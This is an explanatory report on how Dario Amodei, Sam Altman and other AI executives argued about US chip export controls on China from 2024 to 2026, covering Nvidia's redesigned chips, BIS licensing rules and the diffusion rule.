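# AI company leaders' essays and op-eds for chip export controls, 2024–2025

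## AI chips and export controls at the end of 2024

In 2024 and 2025 the heads of leading American AI companies published essays and op-eds about competing with China in artificial intelligence. The most persistent was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei thought that "powerful AI", meaning systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and carry out long tasks on their own, could arrive around 2026 or 2027. He wanted the United States to protect its lead by keeping the best AI chips out of China. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also wrote about the competition. Both men lead frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, argued back, and critics pointed out that the executives' companies stood to gain.

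Since 2022, US chip export controls have forbidden companies to sell certain advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to China and some other countries without a licence. The government had issued three main rounds of these rules by December 2024, and Nvidia had twice redesigned its products to stay within the limits. Much of the later disagreement is about those redesigned chips.

### What the chips do

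Compute is the computing power that specialised chips supply for AI. Companies use it mainly for training and inference. In training, many chips work together to process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that encode its abilities. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the number of chips used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 25,000. In inference, chips run the trained model to answer users. Each answer takes little compute, but a popular model answers so many questions that it can need a great deal of compute long after its training has ended. Researchers also use compute for experiments to find better training methods, as Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, notes in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025).

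When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters. Inference depends more on how fast each chip can read from its memory. A chip can therefore be poor at one and very good at the other, so a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market could still be worth buying.

Demand for more chips rests on the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as their makers put more compute and data into training. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) goes further and attributes most of the historical gains in AI capability to using more compute. Anthropic has a stake in that reading, since it supports the policy the company wants. Egan reports that better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, so reaching today's level should take an eighth as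 much compute in two years. This makes it cheaper to match last year's best model, but developing the most capable model keeps getting more expensive.

### Why so few companies can supply them

Governments that want to slow a rival restrict its access to chips mainly because chips are physical objects and only a handful of companies can make the best ones. Know-how is harder to control because it spreads through papers, job moves and conversation.

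Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were first made for video games but turned out to suit AI because they do many calculations in parallel. *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, ranks Nvidia first among AI chip designers by revenue and by use in research. It lists Nvidia's main products, from least to most powerful, as the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022). The H100 became the industry's standard for comparison, and analysts still convert other chips into "H100 equivalents". The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory.

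Nvidia does not manufacture these designs. Only Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung could, according to the same briefing, and TSMC makes Nvidia's flagship AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the other equipment.

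Memory is a further bottleneck. An AI chip sits idle unless data reach it fast enough, so chipmakers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. SK Hynix had 53 per cent of the HBM market in 2023, Samsung 38 and Micron 9, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. One industry analyst estimates that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Every company in this supply chain is American or based in a US partner such as Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

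### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods, defined by technical characteristics, and an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk. A company must apply to BIS before sending a controlled chip to a restricted country, or almost anything of US origin to some listed organisations. BIS regulations allow the departments of Defense, Energy and State to review any application. In the Act, Congress stated its view that a decision should generally take no more than 30 days, and it barred BIS from charging a fee to consider an application.

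Export "bans" reported in newspapers are usually licence requirements with a stated policy of refusal, called a "presumption of denial". BIS made clear in 2023 that this presumption still leaves room to approve individual cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An administration can therefore open or close a market by granting or withholding licences, without rewriting the rule.

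The controls also cover goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company.

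Enforcement is weaker than the rules' legal reach suggests. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* points out, and relies heavily on exporters to police their customers. Exporters are liable only for violations they knew about or had reason to know about. The largest administrative fine in the bureau's history was $300 million, while China's AI chip market is worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that BIS had not done a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016 and that poor information-sharing weakened joint licence reviews.

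### Three rounds of controls

| Date of the controls | Nvidia AI chips newly restricted | AI chips Nvidia then offered China |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2022 | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | A800, H800 | H20, L20, L2 |
| December 2024 | None | H20, L20, L2 |

The US government first restricted Nvidia on 26 August 2022, when it told the company by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. This account comes from a company statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Fortune (2022) reported that the company could lose up to $400 million in sales.

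On 7 October 2022 the government turned this into a general rule, announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). A chip needed a licence if its total processing performance passed 4,800 and its interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data, passed 600 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The rule also set a presumption of denial for licences to export equipment to Chinese-owned factories that made logic chips at the 14 or 16 nanometre generation or newer.

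The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to get under just one. It slowed the interconnect on its chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service puts the H800's interconnect speed at 400 gigabytes per second and CSIS puts it at 300, both well below the limit. According to CSIS, BIS underestimated what a buyer could do by combining many weaker chips, and it relied too heavily on interconnect speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after sale. The H800 was openly sold for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington policy group. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for the models that prompted Amodei's January 2025 essay.

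BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023 with *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It dropped the interconnect test and kept the processing threshold. To stop buyers getting around the limit with many small, efficient chips, it also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. Under the density test, a chip with a processing score as low as 1,600 could now need a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it took delivery, and to dozens of countries through which chips might be shipped onward.

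In a stock-market filing the same day, Nvidia (2023) listed the products that now needed a licence, including the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Future products above the thresholds would need one too. Nvidia warned investors that it had "no assurance" of getting licences. The chip rules were due to take effect in mid-November, but Fortune (2023) reported that, a week after the announcement, Nvidia said the government had applied them to its data-centre chips immediately. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later promised that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a threshold and enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

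Nvidia redesigned its chips, and the H20, L20 and L2 followed within weeks. The H20 became the most important. It had fewer working processor cores than the H100, which kept its score down under the export rules, but it had fast, plentiful memory. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the three new chips was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference with large language models. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI judged the H20 poor value for training frontier models but not for running them, and recommended banning it. No control on the new chips followed for more than a year. Nvidia at one point expected to sell over a million H20s in China in 2024, for about $12 billion.

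The December 2024 controls did not restrict the H20. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes measures to limit China's ability to make its own chips. BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and 140 organisations to the Entity List, and it restricted advanced HBM for all of China for the first time. HBM2, the oldest usable generation, remained available under conditions. The H20 carries much newer memory, but according to CSIS it was not covered because the memory rule exempts HBM that a manufacturer has permanently attached to a processor, and BIS had not changed the limits for processors.

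At the end of 2024, a Chinese company could lawfully import the H20, but needed a licence that BIS was unlikely to grant to import an H800, H100 or H200. Some companies got controlled chips through smugglers, and reporters at The Information had found at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth over $100 million. Remote access, the rental of controlled chips in data centres abroad, also remained largely open. BIS tried to narrow these routes in January 2025 with the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited chip exports to most of them. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

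### Huawei's Ascend chips

China's main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, whose current models in late 2024 were the 910B and 910C. Huawei designs the chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer, can make them. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it reaches the 7 nanometre generation by exposing each layer several times on older equipment, which is slow. CSIS reports that SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7 nanometre wafers a month but was still processing only in the low tens of thousands.

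Huawei relied heavily on foreign suppliers. It used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies, the bare pieces of processed silicon, from TSMC, according to the Institute for Progress. Its memory came mostly from Samsung. Washington ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China in November 2024, and the December rule restricted memory exports to China. Huawei's output before those dates is therefore weak evidence of how much, or how little, it could produce on its own. Chinese buyers were nonetheless turning to Huawei's Ascend chips during 2024, partly because the Chinese government reportedly told them to buy less from Nvidia. In early 2025, CSIS still placed Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing.

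### A lead in chips and a lead in models

A lead in compute is measured by the quantity and quality of one side's chips relative to the other's, and a lead in models by the number of months a rival needs to match the best system. Writers on export controls often conflate the two, but a country can have a large lead in compute and a small one in models. The American compute lead is large. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in total processing performance. Yet in the same paper, Anthropic puts US models only "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. Egan notes that DeepSeek released its R1 model, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1 came out.

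Labs with fewer chips can catch up partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. On Egan's figure, a lab with an eighth of its rival's compute and no new chips could match the rival's current model once that requirement had halved three times, which would take about two years. The observed gap was much shorter, for several reasons. A lab only has to match the compute behind one model, which is a small part of a country's total. Its own supply of chips grows, sometimes through legal purchases. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and many observers believe DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models. Release dates also measure the gap only roughly, because companies hold finished models back for different lengths of time.

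Chips still matter to the follower. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought access to compute was all that kept DeepSeek from the Western frontier. Each had something to gain by saying so, though they wanted opposite policies. Compute also determines how widely a country can use a model, because inference needs chips for every user and every copy. After DeepSeek's success, CSIS still saw a persistent shortage in China of compute for running models at scale.

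## Sam Altman's 2024 op-ed and OpenAI's later position

Sam Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?", an op-ed about China and AI, in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, about three months before Amodei published the first of his long essays. Nvidia was then lawfully selling the H20 to Chinese companies, and the diffusion rule was six months away. Altman made four proposals, one of which partly concerned chips.

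### The choice and the four proposals

Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and argued that either the United States and its allies would build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024). His argument leaves out a world in which both sides have comparable systems, which Amodei later treated as the likely result of weak chip controls.

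To show that rivals were serious, Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would "become the ruler of the world" and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Both show ambition but not how close either country was to leading. He was more concrete about the consequences of an authoritarian lead, warning that such governments would make foreign companies hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

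Altman previewed the op-ed in a telephone interview the day before publication, and Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes each of the proposals. He wanted companies and the government to develop defences against hackers who might steal model weights or training data. He also wanted far more data centres and power plants, which he compared with the early fibre-optic and coaxial cables that had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution. He grouped export controls and foreign investment under "commercial diplomacy". Finally, he wanted international norms for AI, and suggested as models the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and ICANN, which the US government set up in 1998 to standardise the internet's system of names.

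### What Altman asked for on chips

In his commercial diplomacy proposal, Altman asked for "clarity around how the United States intends to implement export controls" and foreign investment rules as AI systems spread around the world. He also wanted "rules of the road" for which chips, training data and code could go into the data centres other countries were racing to build.

Both requests concern third countries more than China. The October 2023 rule already required licences for dozens of them. BIS decided licence applications case by case, so a company planning a large data centre in one of these countries could not be sure of getting the chips. Clear rules, whether strict or loose, would have removed that uncertainty.

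In this passage, Altman asked for clarity, not tighter controls, although GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes him as urging "additional export controls". He named no chip and proposed no new threshold, even though the H20 was by then the obvious gap in the rules.

The published extracts give no date for advanced AI either, which matters because the case for chip controls depends heavily on timing. If very powerful systems are two years away, holding a rival back by one year could decide who gets them first. If they are twenty years away, the rival has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to do so. In 2024 Altman relied on the general claim that the American lead was "far from guaranteed", whereas Amodei later tied his case to a date.

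### Replies to the op-ed

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, answered the same day with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. In it, executive director Jason Green-Lowe agreed that the country needed better cybersecurity and clear export controls, but he called the safety part of Altman's agenda "vaporware", a term for software that a company announces and never delivers. He said Altman was seeking investments that would help his own business while making vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. The charge is fair to the proposals as printed, since Altman asked for public money and government partnership soon but for no immediate limits on companies like his.

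Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", as every emerging technology industry does when it seeks subsidies. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, noted that Altman worried about hackers stealing OpenAI's training data but did not mention OpenAI taking that data from its creators, or the climate cost of using so much electricity. GZERO Media, which reported both responses, suggested that the timing was political, since Kamala Harris had just entered the presidential race and a Republican win no longer looked certain. Altman told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever won.

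### OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan

After Donald Trump won the election, his administration invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission of 13 March 2025 gave a far more detailed position on chips than Altman's op-ed. Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed it. DeepSeek had released R1 by then, and Lehane wrote that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing" (Lehane, 2025).

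The diffusion rule, due to take effect in May, was the main export question before the new administration. OpenAI proposed to keep its three tiers of countries and change who belonged in them:

| Tier | Countries, under OpenAI's proposal | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Those that commit to "democratic AI principles" and pose little risk of passing chips on | Wide access to US chips, with security requirements and no national cap on compute |
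| II | Only those with a record of letting controlled chips or other US technology reach Tier III | Stricter controls, with a route into Tier I |
| III | China and a small group of countries aligned with it | Existing chip controls, and possibly broader ones |

OpenAI's biggest proposed changes were to end the caps and shrink the middle tier, Tier II. The Biden rule had put some 120 countries in that tier and limited how many chips each could receive. OpenAI would have moved those countries to Tier I unless they had a history of leaks. A buyer in a Tier II country could have received advanced chips if it met Tier I security standards and accepted extra corporate controls and technical safeguards against diversion.

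OpenAI was stricter on China than Altman had been in the op-ed. Lehane suggested that the government could extend its controls to chips "required for large-scale inference and RL training". RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. Lehane did not name the H20, but that chip fits the description well. He also suggested controls on the components used to make AI chips, and a coordinated international ban on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips.

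OpenAI's summary of the proposals, OpenAI (2025), describes the export strategy as applying a "commercial growth lens", and the submission uses terms from business plans. A company's total addressable market is everyone who might buy its product, and its serviceable addressable market is the part it can realistically reach. Lehane defined the first as the whole world "less the PRC and its few allies" and the second as the countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails". The aim was to persuade as many of those countries as possible to commit.

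OpenAI also cited competition with China to support requests that had little to do with chips. It wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, arguing that those rules would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. It also wanted to keep training on copyrighted works, and Lehane warned that without that right "the race for AI is effectively over". This was roughly what Bade had predicted, and it is a reason to check each request separately. For example, Chinese access to copyrighted data may or may not be a good argument for changing American copyright law, but it has no bearing on whether chip controls work.

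In its own proposals for the plan, Google wanted any new rule to avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to the law and policy site Just Security. Nvidia opposed the diffusion rule outright, while Anthropic supported it, PBS reported. OpenAI's position in March was between Nvidia's and Anthropic's.

### The Senate hearing in May 2025

Eight weeks later, OpenAI's position moved closer to Nvidia's. Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, just after the Commerce Department announced that it would replace the diffusion rule. The chairman, Ted Cruz, called it a bad rule and asked the witnesses what should come next. According to the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Altman said he too was glad to see it go. He accepted that there would need to be "some constraints" but preferred a policy of "winning diffusion instead of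 stopping diffusion".

He then said OpenAI would build its biggest data centres, do its core research and train its models in the United States, and build inference centres with partners abroad. An inference centre cannot run a model without its weights, so the weights, which Altman had wanted in 2024 to protect from hackers, would still be in data centres in several countries. OpenAI had partly anticipated this in March, when it proposed cybersecurity rules for foreign sites, a ban on Chinese equipment in them and a bar on ties with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries.

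Cruz had mentioned Nvidia's view that American chips should go everywhere, "even in China", but Altman did not address it. Earlier in the hearing he had told Senator Andy Kim that "we want the whole world on the U.S. stack", from chips to applications. Taken literally, "the whole world" would include China and contradict the March submission, though he may have meant the submission's narrower market.

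Kim also asked whether countries that build on American infrastructure will go on to use American products. "It probably does make it marginally more likely," Altman replied. That is a modest claim, given how heavily the case against country caps relied on this argument. If chip exports do little to increase the use of American products, exporting more chips brings less influence than the phrase "winning diffusion" implies. Altman's stronger reason was security, because a model trained on chips and software that Americans do not trust might contain back doors.

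The other executives also wanted fewer limits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose Copilot products ran largely on OpenAI's models, asked for an end to the caps on Tier II countries, and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD asked for simpler rules. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China* describes their testimony as part of a wider campaign by technology companies for looser chip restrictions. Later that month the administration rescinded the rule and promised a replacement, but gave no timetable. *Government Updates*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that controls on exports to more than 40 countries stayed in place. The caps were gone, but Altman still did not have the clarity he had asked for in 2024.

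In his written statement to the committee, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) was confident that OpenAI would reach artificial general intelligence during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He defined this loosely as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", a lower bar than Amodei's powerful AI. He expected capable software engineering tools in 2025, possible scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. The 2026 forecast has held up, though more in mathematics than in climate, health and national security, the fields he named. OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had made advances on ten major open problems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

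Altman drew a different policy conclusion from his forecast than Amodei did, arguing for more American chips, energy and data centres. His written statement does not mention export controls, but it promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme under which OpenAI would help governments build data centres and those governments would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project in the United States. Caps on chip exports would have limited what OpenAI could offer many of those governments.

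### Doubts about whether controls work

In August 2025 Altman went further and questioned the controls on China. The government had banned the H20 in April and reversed the decision in July. When journalists asked Altman whether it would be reassuring if fewer advanced chips reached China, he said, "My instinct is that doesn't work," according to Asianet Newsable. He told CNBC that the government might control the wrong thing, or that people might "build fabs [chip factories] or find other workarounds", as quoted in Windows Central's *I'm worried about China*. In the reported remarks he did not ask Washington to lift the controls.

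Both workarounds were real but limited. Smugglers brought about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the April ban, according to a Financial Times estimate cited by Windows Central. That is only about a third of the $3 billion a quarter that Nvidia had once expected from legal H20 sales in China in 2024. SMIC's fabs were still producing far fewer advanced chips than the company had earlier hoped.

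Altman also thought China could "probably" build inference capacity faster than the United States. He had told the Senate in May that the cost of AI would eventually converge on the cost of energy. If so, a country that builds power stations quickly can make up for less efficient chips by running more of them, provided that it can get enough chips. CSIS had seen a persistent shortage of inference compute in China. Altman's view is also in tension with OpenAI's own suggestion, five months earlier, that Washington extend its controls to inference chips.

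Altman also responded to China by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI published two of them days before it released GPT-5 that August. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances*, so a developer could run it on modest hardware. Altman said that without such a release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this "loomed large" in the decision. Export controls do little to stop Chinese open models from spreading once they have been trained. By February 2026, Altman was calling the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable" and in some areas "near the frontier", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026).

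### "Democratic AI" in 2026 and OpenAI's market

In July 2026 Altman was still describing a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, he and Amodei agreed about the threat, but Altman wanted to spread American AI quickly, while Amodei wanted above all to keep China from getting the chips. The article adds that Altman's commercial diplomacy, which pairs export controls with AI exports to friendly states, is "also a fair description of OpenAI's addressable market".

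OpenAI's policy closely fits its commercial interests. It would restrict chips for China and its allies, and would push Huawei's hardware and DeepSeek's models out of partner countries. Because OpenAI had already left China out of its market, the restrictions would cost it few sales and would hold back some of its strongest competitors. The policy would promote data centres and American AI services almost everywhere else, where OpenAI hoped to grow. Nvidia shared OpenAI's interest in lifting the caps on third countries but stood to lose a great deal from a ban on sales to China. This may explain why Altman could side with Nvidia against the diffusion rule in May, two months after OpenAI had suggested tighter controls on China. OpenAI's commercial interest does not make Altman wrong about adoption, but his own word "marginally" is a better guide to the strength of that argument.

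Heads of other frontier AI companies wrote mostly about different questions. In the July 2026 essays that Axios compares, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence". The group includes no essay by Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Amodei's is the only essay that Axios describes as calling for tighter chip controls.

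## Dario Amodei's first statements: "Machines of Loving Grace" and the Wall Street Journal op-ed

Dario Amodei first made his case for democracies to lead in AI in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he published on his website in October 2024. Most of it is about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries, and chips come up only in a few paragraphs on international politics. Three months later, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wrote a Wall Street Journal op-ed that was mainly about chips. They described powerful AI as the essay had, but were more confident about when it would arrive.

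### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei avoids the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he finds it imprecise and associates it with science fiction and hype. Amodei defines powerful AI as a model with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and it does so better than the most capable humans.
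- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them on its own, asking questions when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or cooperate as human colleagues would.

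He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Chips matter so much to his argument because they limit how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries had equally good models, the one with enough chips to run ten times as many copies would be more powerful.

Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but added that it could take much longer and that many people doubted it would come soon or at all. For the rest of the essay he assumed it would come "reasonably soon". He offered little evidence for the date. He mentioned that companies expected to have enough chips by about 2027 to run millions of copies of a model, but that has no bearing on how intelligent each copy would be. By 2026 AI had met the part of his definition of powerful AI about proving unsolved theorems.

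He also expected powerful AI to run into limits, because experiments on cells and animals take time, data can be scarce, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore thought most of the benefits he described would take 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrived.

### The entente strategy

Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy. It seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats, so he wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. His "current guess" at the best way to achieve this was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

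The coalition would use its lead to build military superiority and would share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the coalition's adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer.

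Chip restrictions come early in this plan because they help create the lead that the later steps depend on. Amodei thought even a temporary lead could be useful, since the coalition might be able to turn it into a lasting one. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and warned that it would be very difficult to achieve. In describing the strategy, he did not name China, a chip or a particular export rule, or say how long a lead the coalition would need.

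Altman's op-ed, published three months earlier, had presented only two possible futures, one democratic and one authoritarian. Amodei at least described a way for rival governments to share the benefits, but they would first have to "give up competing with democracies", which the Chinese government might see as little different from defeat.

In a footnote, Amodei credited the name and the rough outline to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Other RAND researchers later recommended a different approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and say that theirs is "not a strategy for winning the race".

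### The objection that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at MIT, answered the essay the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He mainly objected to the phrase "scaling quickly". If the United States races, he argued, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race", arguing that researchers were closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it, so whichever country built it first would probably lose control of it.

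Tegmark proposed instead that each country promote "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, under national safety standards. Companies would have to hold back AGI until they could give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines do. He expected governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they had for medicines.

This objection is stronger against scaling quickly than against chip restrictions, which slow one side without speeding up the other. Amodei relied on this difference in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, but accelerating leaves less time to be careful. He argued that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe, whereas neither country would dare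 to slow down if they were level. He admitted that the approach "may be futile".

Amodei's answer assumes that American companies would use some of the lead to work on safety. He pointed out that a single law could make all of them do so, but Congress had not passed one.

He also assumed that China would race whatever the United States did, which critics dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025) denied that a race to AGI had begun. The researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this judgement and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. If so, the entente Amodei wanted could itself lead China to race.

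### The op-ed's argument

Amodei and Pottinger (2025) addressed the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. The Wall Street Journal published the op-ed on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, and printed it the next day. By then, Pottinger chaired the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

By 2027, they wrote, the leading labs' AI "will likely" surpass Nobel laureates in most branches of science and engineering. They argued that the first nations to build such systems would gain a strategic advantage, and that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades because gains in AI would probably compound. If the United States failed to lead, another country, most likely China, could overtake it economically and militarily.

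Amodei and Pottinger then argued that export controls "appear to have been effective". They cited the head of a leading Chinese AI company, who had recently called the embargo on high-end chips his main obstacle. They did not name him, but the description fits Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. His remark suggests that the controls hurt, but it does not show how far they had set Chinese models back.

They also wrote that the controls "began during the first Trump term". That administration did cut Huawei off from TSMC, but the government first restricted sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China in 2022, under Joe Biden. Tracing the controls to Trump's first term was better suited to persuading him to continue them.

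They saw third countries as the main weakness in the controls. They wrote that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import advanced American chips. They gave no example or figure, but CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes much the same gap, involving third-party buyers and rented data centres abroad.

Amodei and Pottinger proposed three remedies:

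- Data centres in countries that China might use should get American-designed chips only if they meet verifiable security standards and promise not to help China's AI efforts.
- The government should track exports of AI hardware.
- The largest and most critical AI data centres should stay in the United States and its closest partners.

The Wall Street Journal op-ed did not explain who would inspect the data centres or track the chips. BIS was the obvious candidate, but it was already stretched. The op-ed also did not call for the national caps on chips that the diffusion rule later imposed, or mention the H20, which Amodei said should be banned in the ChinaTalk interview a few weeks later.

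The rest of their advice was closer to Altman's. They welcomed Trump's promises to improve energy infrastructure and cut regulation so that companies could build data centres faster. They also wanted the government to use AI more and to assess the national-security threats AI systems pose.

### A week before the diffusion rule

BIS released the diffusion rule on 13 January, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). A draft had been circulating for weeks. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the software and cloud company Oracle, attacked it on 19 December in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) and again on 5 January, the day before the op-ed, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025). The trade publication Breaking Defense (2025) concluded from the second post that Glueck had read a near-final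 draft.

The op-ed therefore came too late to shape the rule, but it could still influence whether Trump's officials kept it. Amodei and Pottinger did not name the rule, but their remedies resemble it closely enough that they may have known it was coming.

### Whether buyers would turn to Huawei

Glueck had predicted that the framework would give most of the world's advanced AI business to China. Amodei and Pottinger answered this kind of objection by arguing that countries would have an incentive to accept American conditions because American chips were better. They said Huawei's Ascend chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's best, and that China might not be able to make enough of them. As evidence, they pointed out that there was no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips outside China.

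They were probably right in the short run. CSIS worried that the rule would harm American alliances, but it also thought that Huawei and other Chinese companies could not replace Nvidia soon. The low estimate of Huawei's 2026 output that Anthropic later cited fits their claim about capacity.

The missing clusters are weaker evidence than they seem of what countries would do once Washington limited the supply of Nvidia's chips. In January 2025 most countries could still buy them, some with a licence, so they had little reason to buy Huawei's. Countries that accept the American conditions can choose the better chip, but those that reject them, or that Washington turns away, have to choose between Huawei's Ascend and nothing. CSIS thought the real risk was how countries in the rule's middle tier would adapt over the long run.

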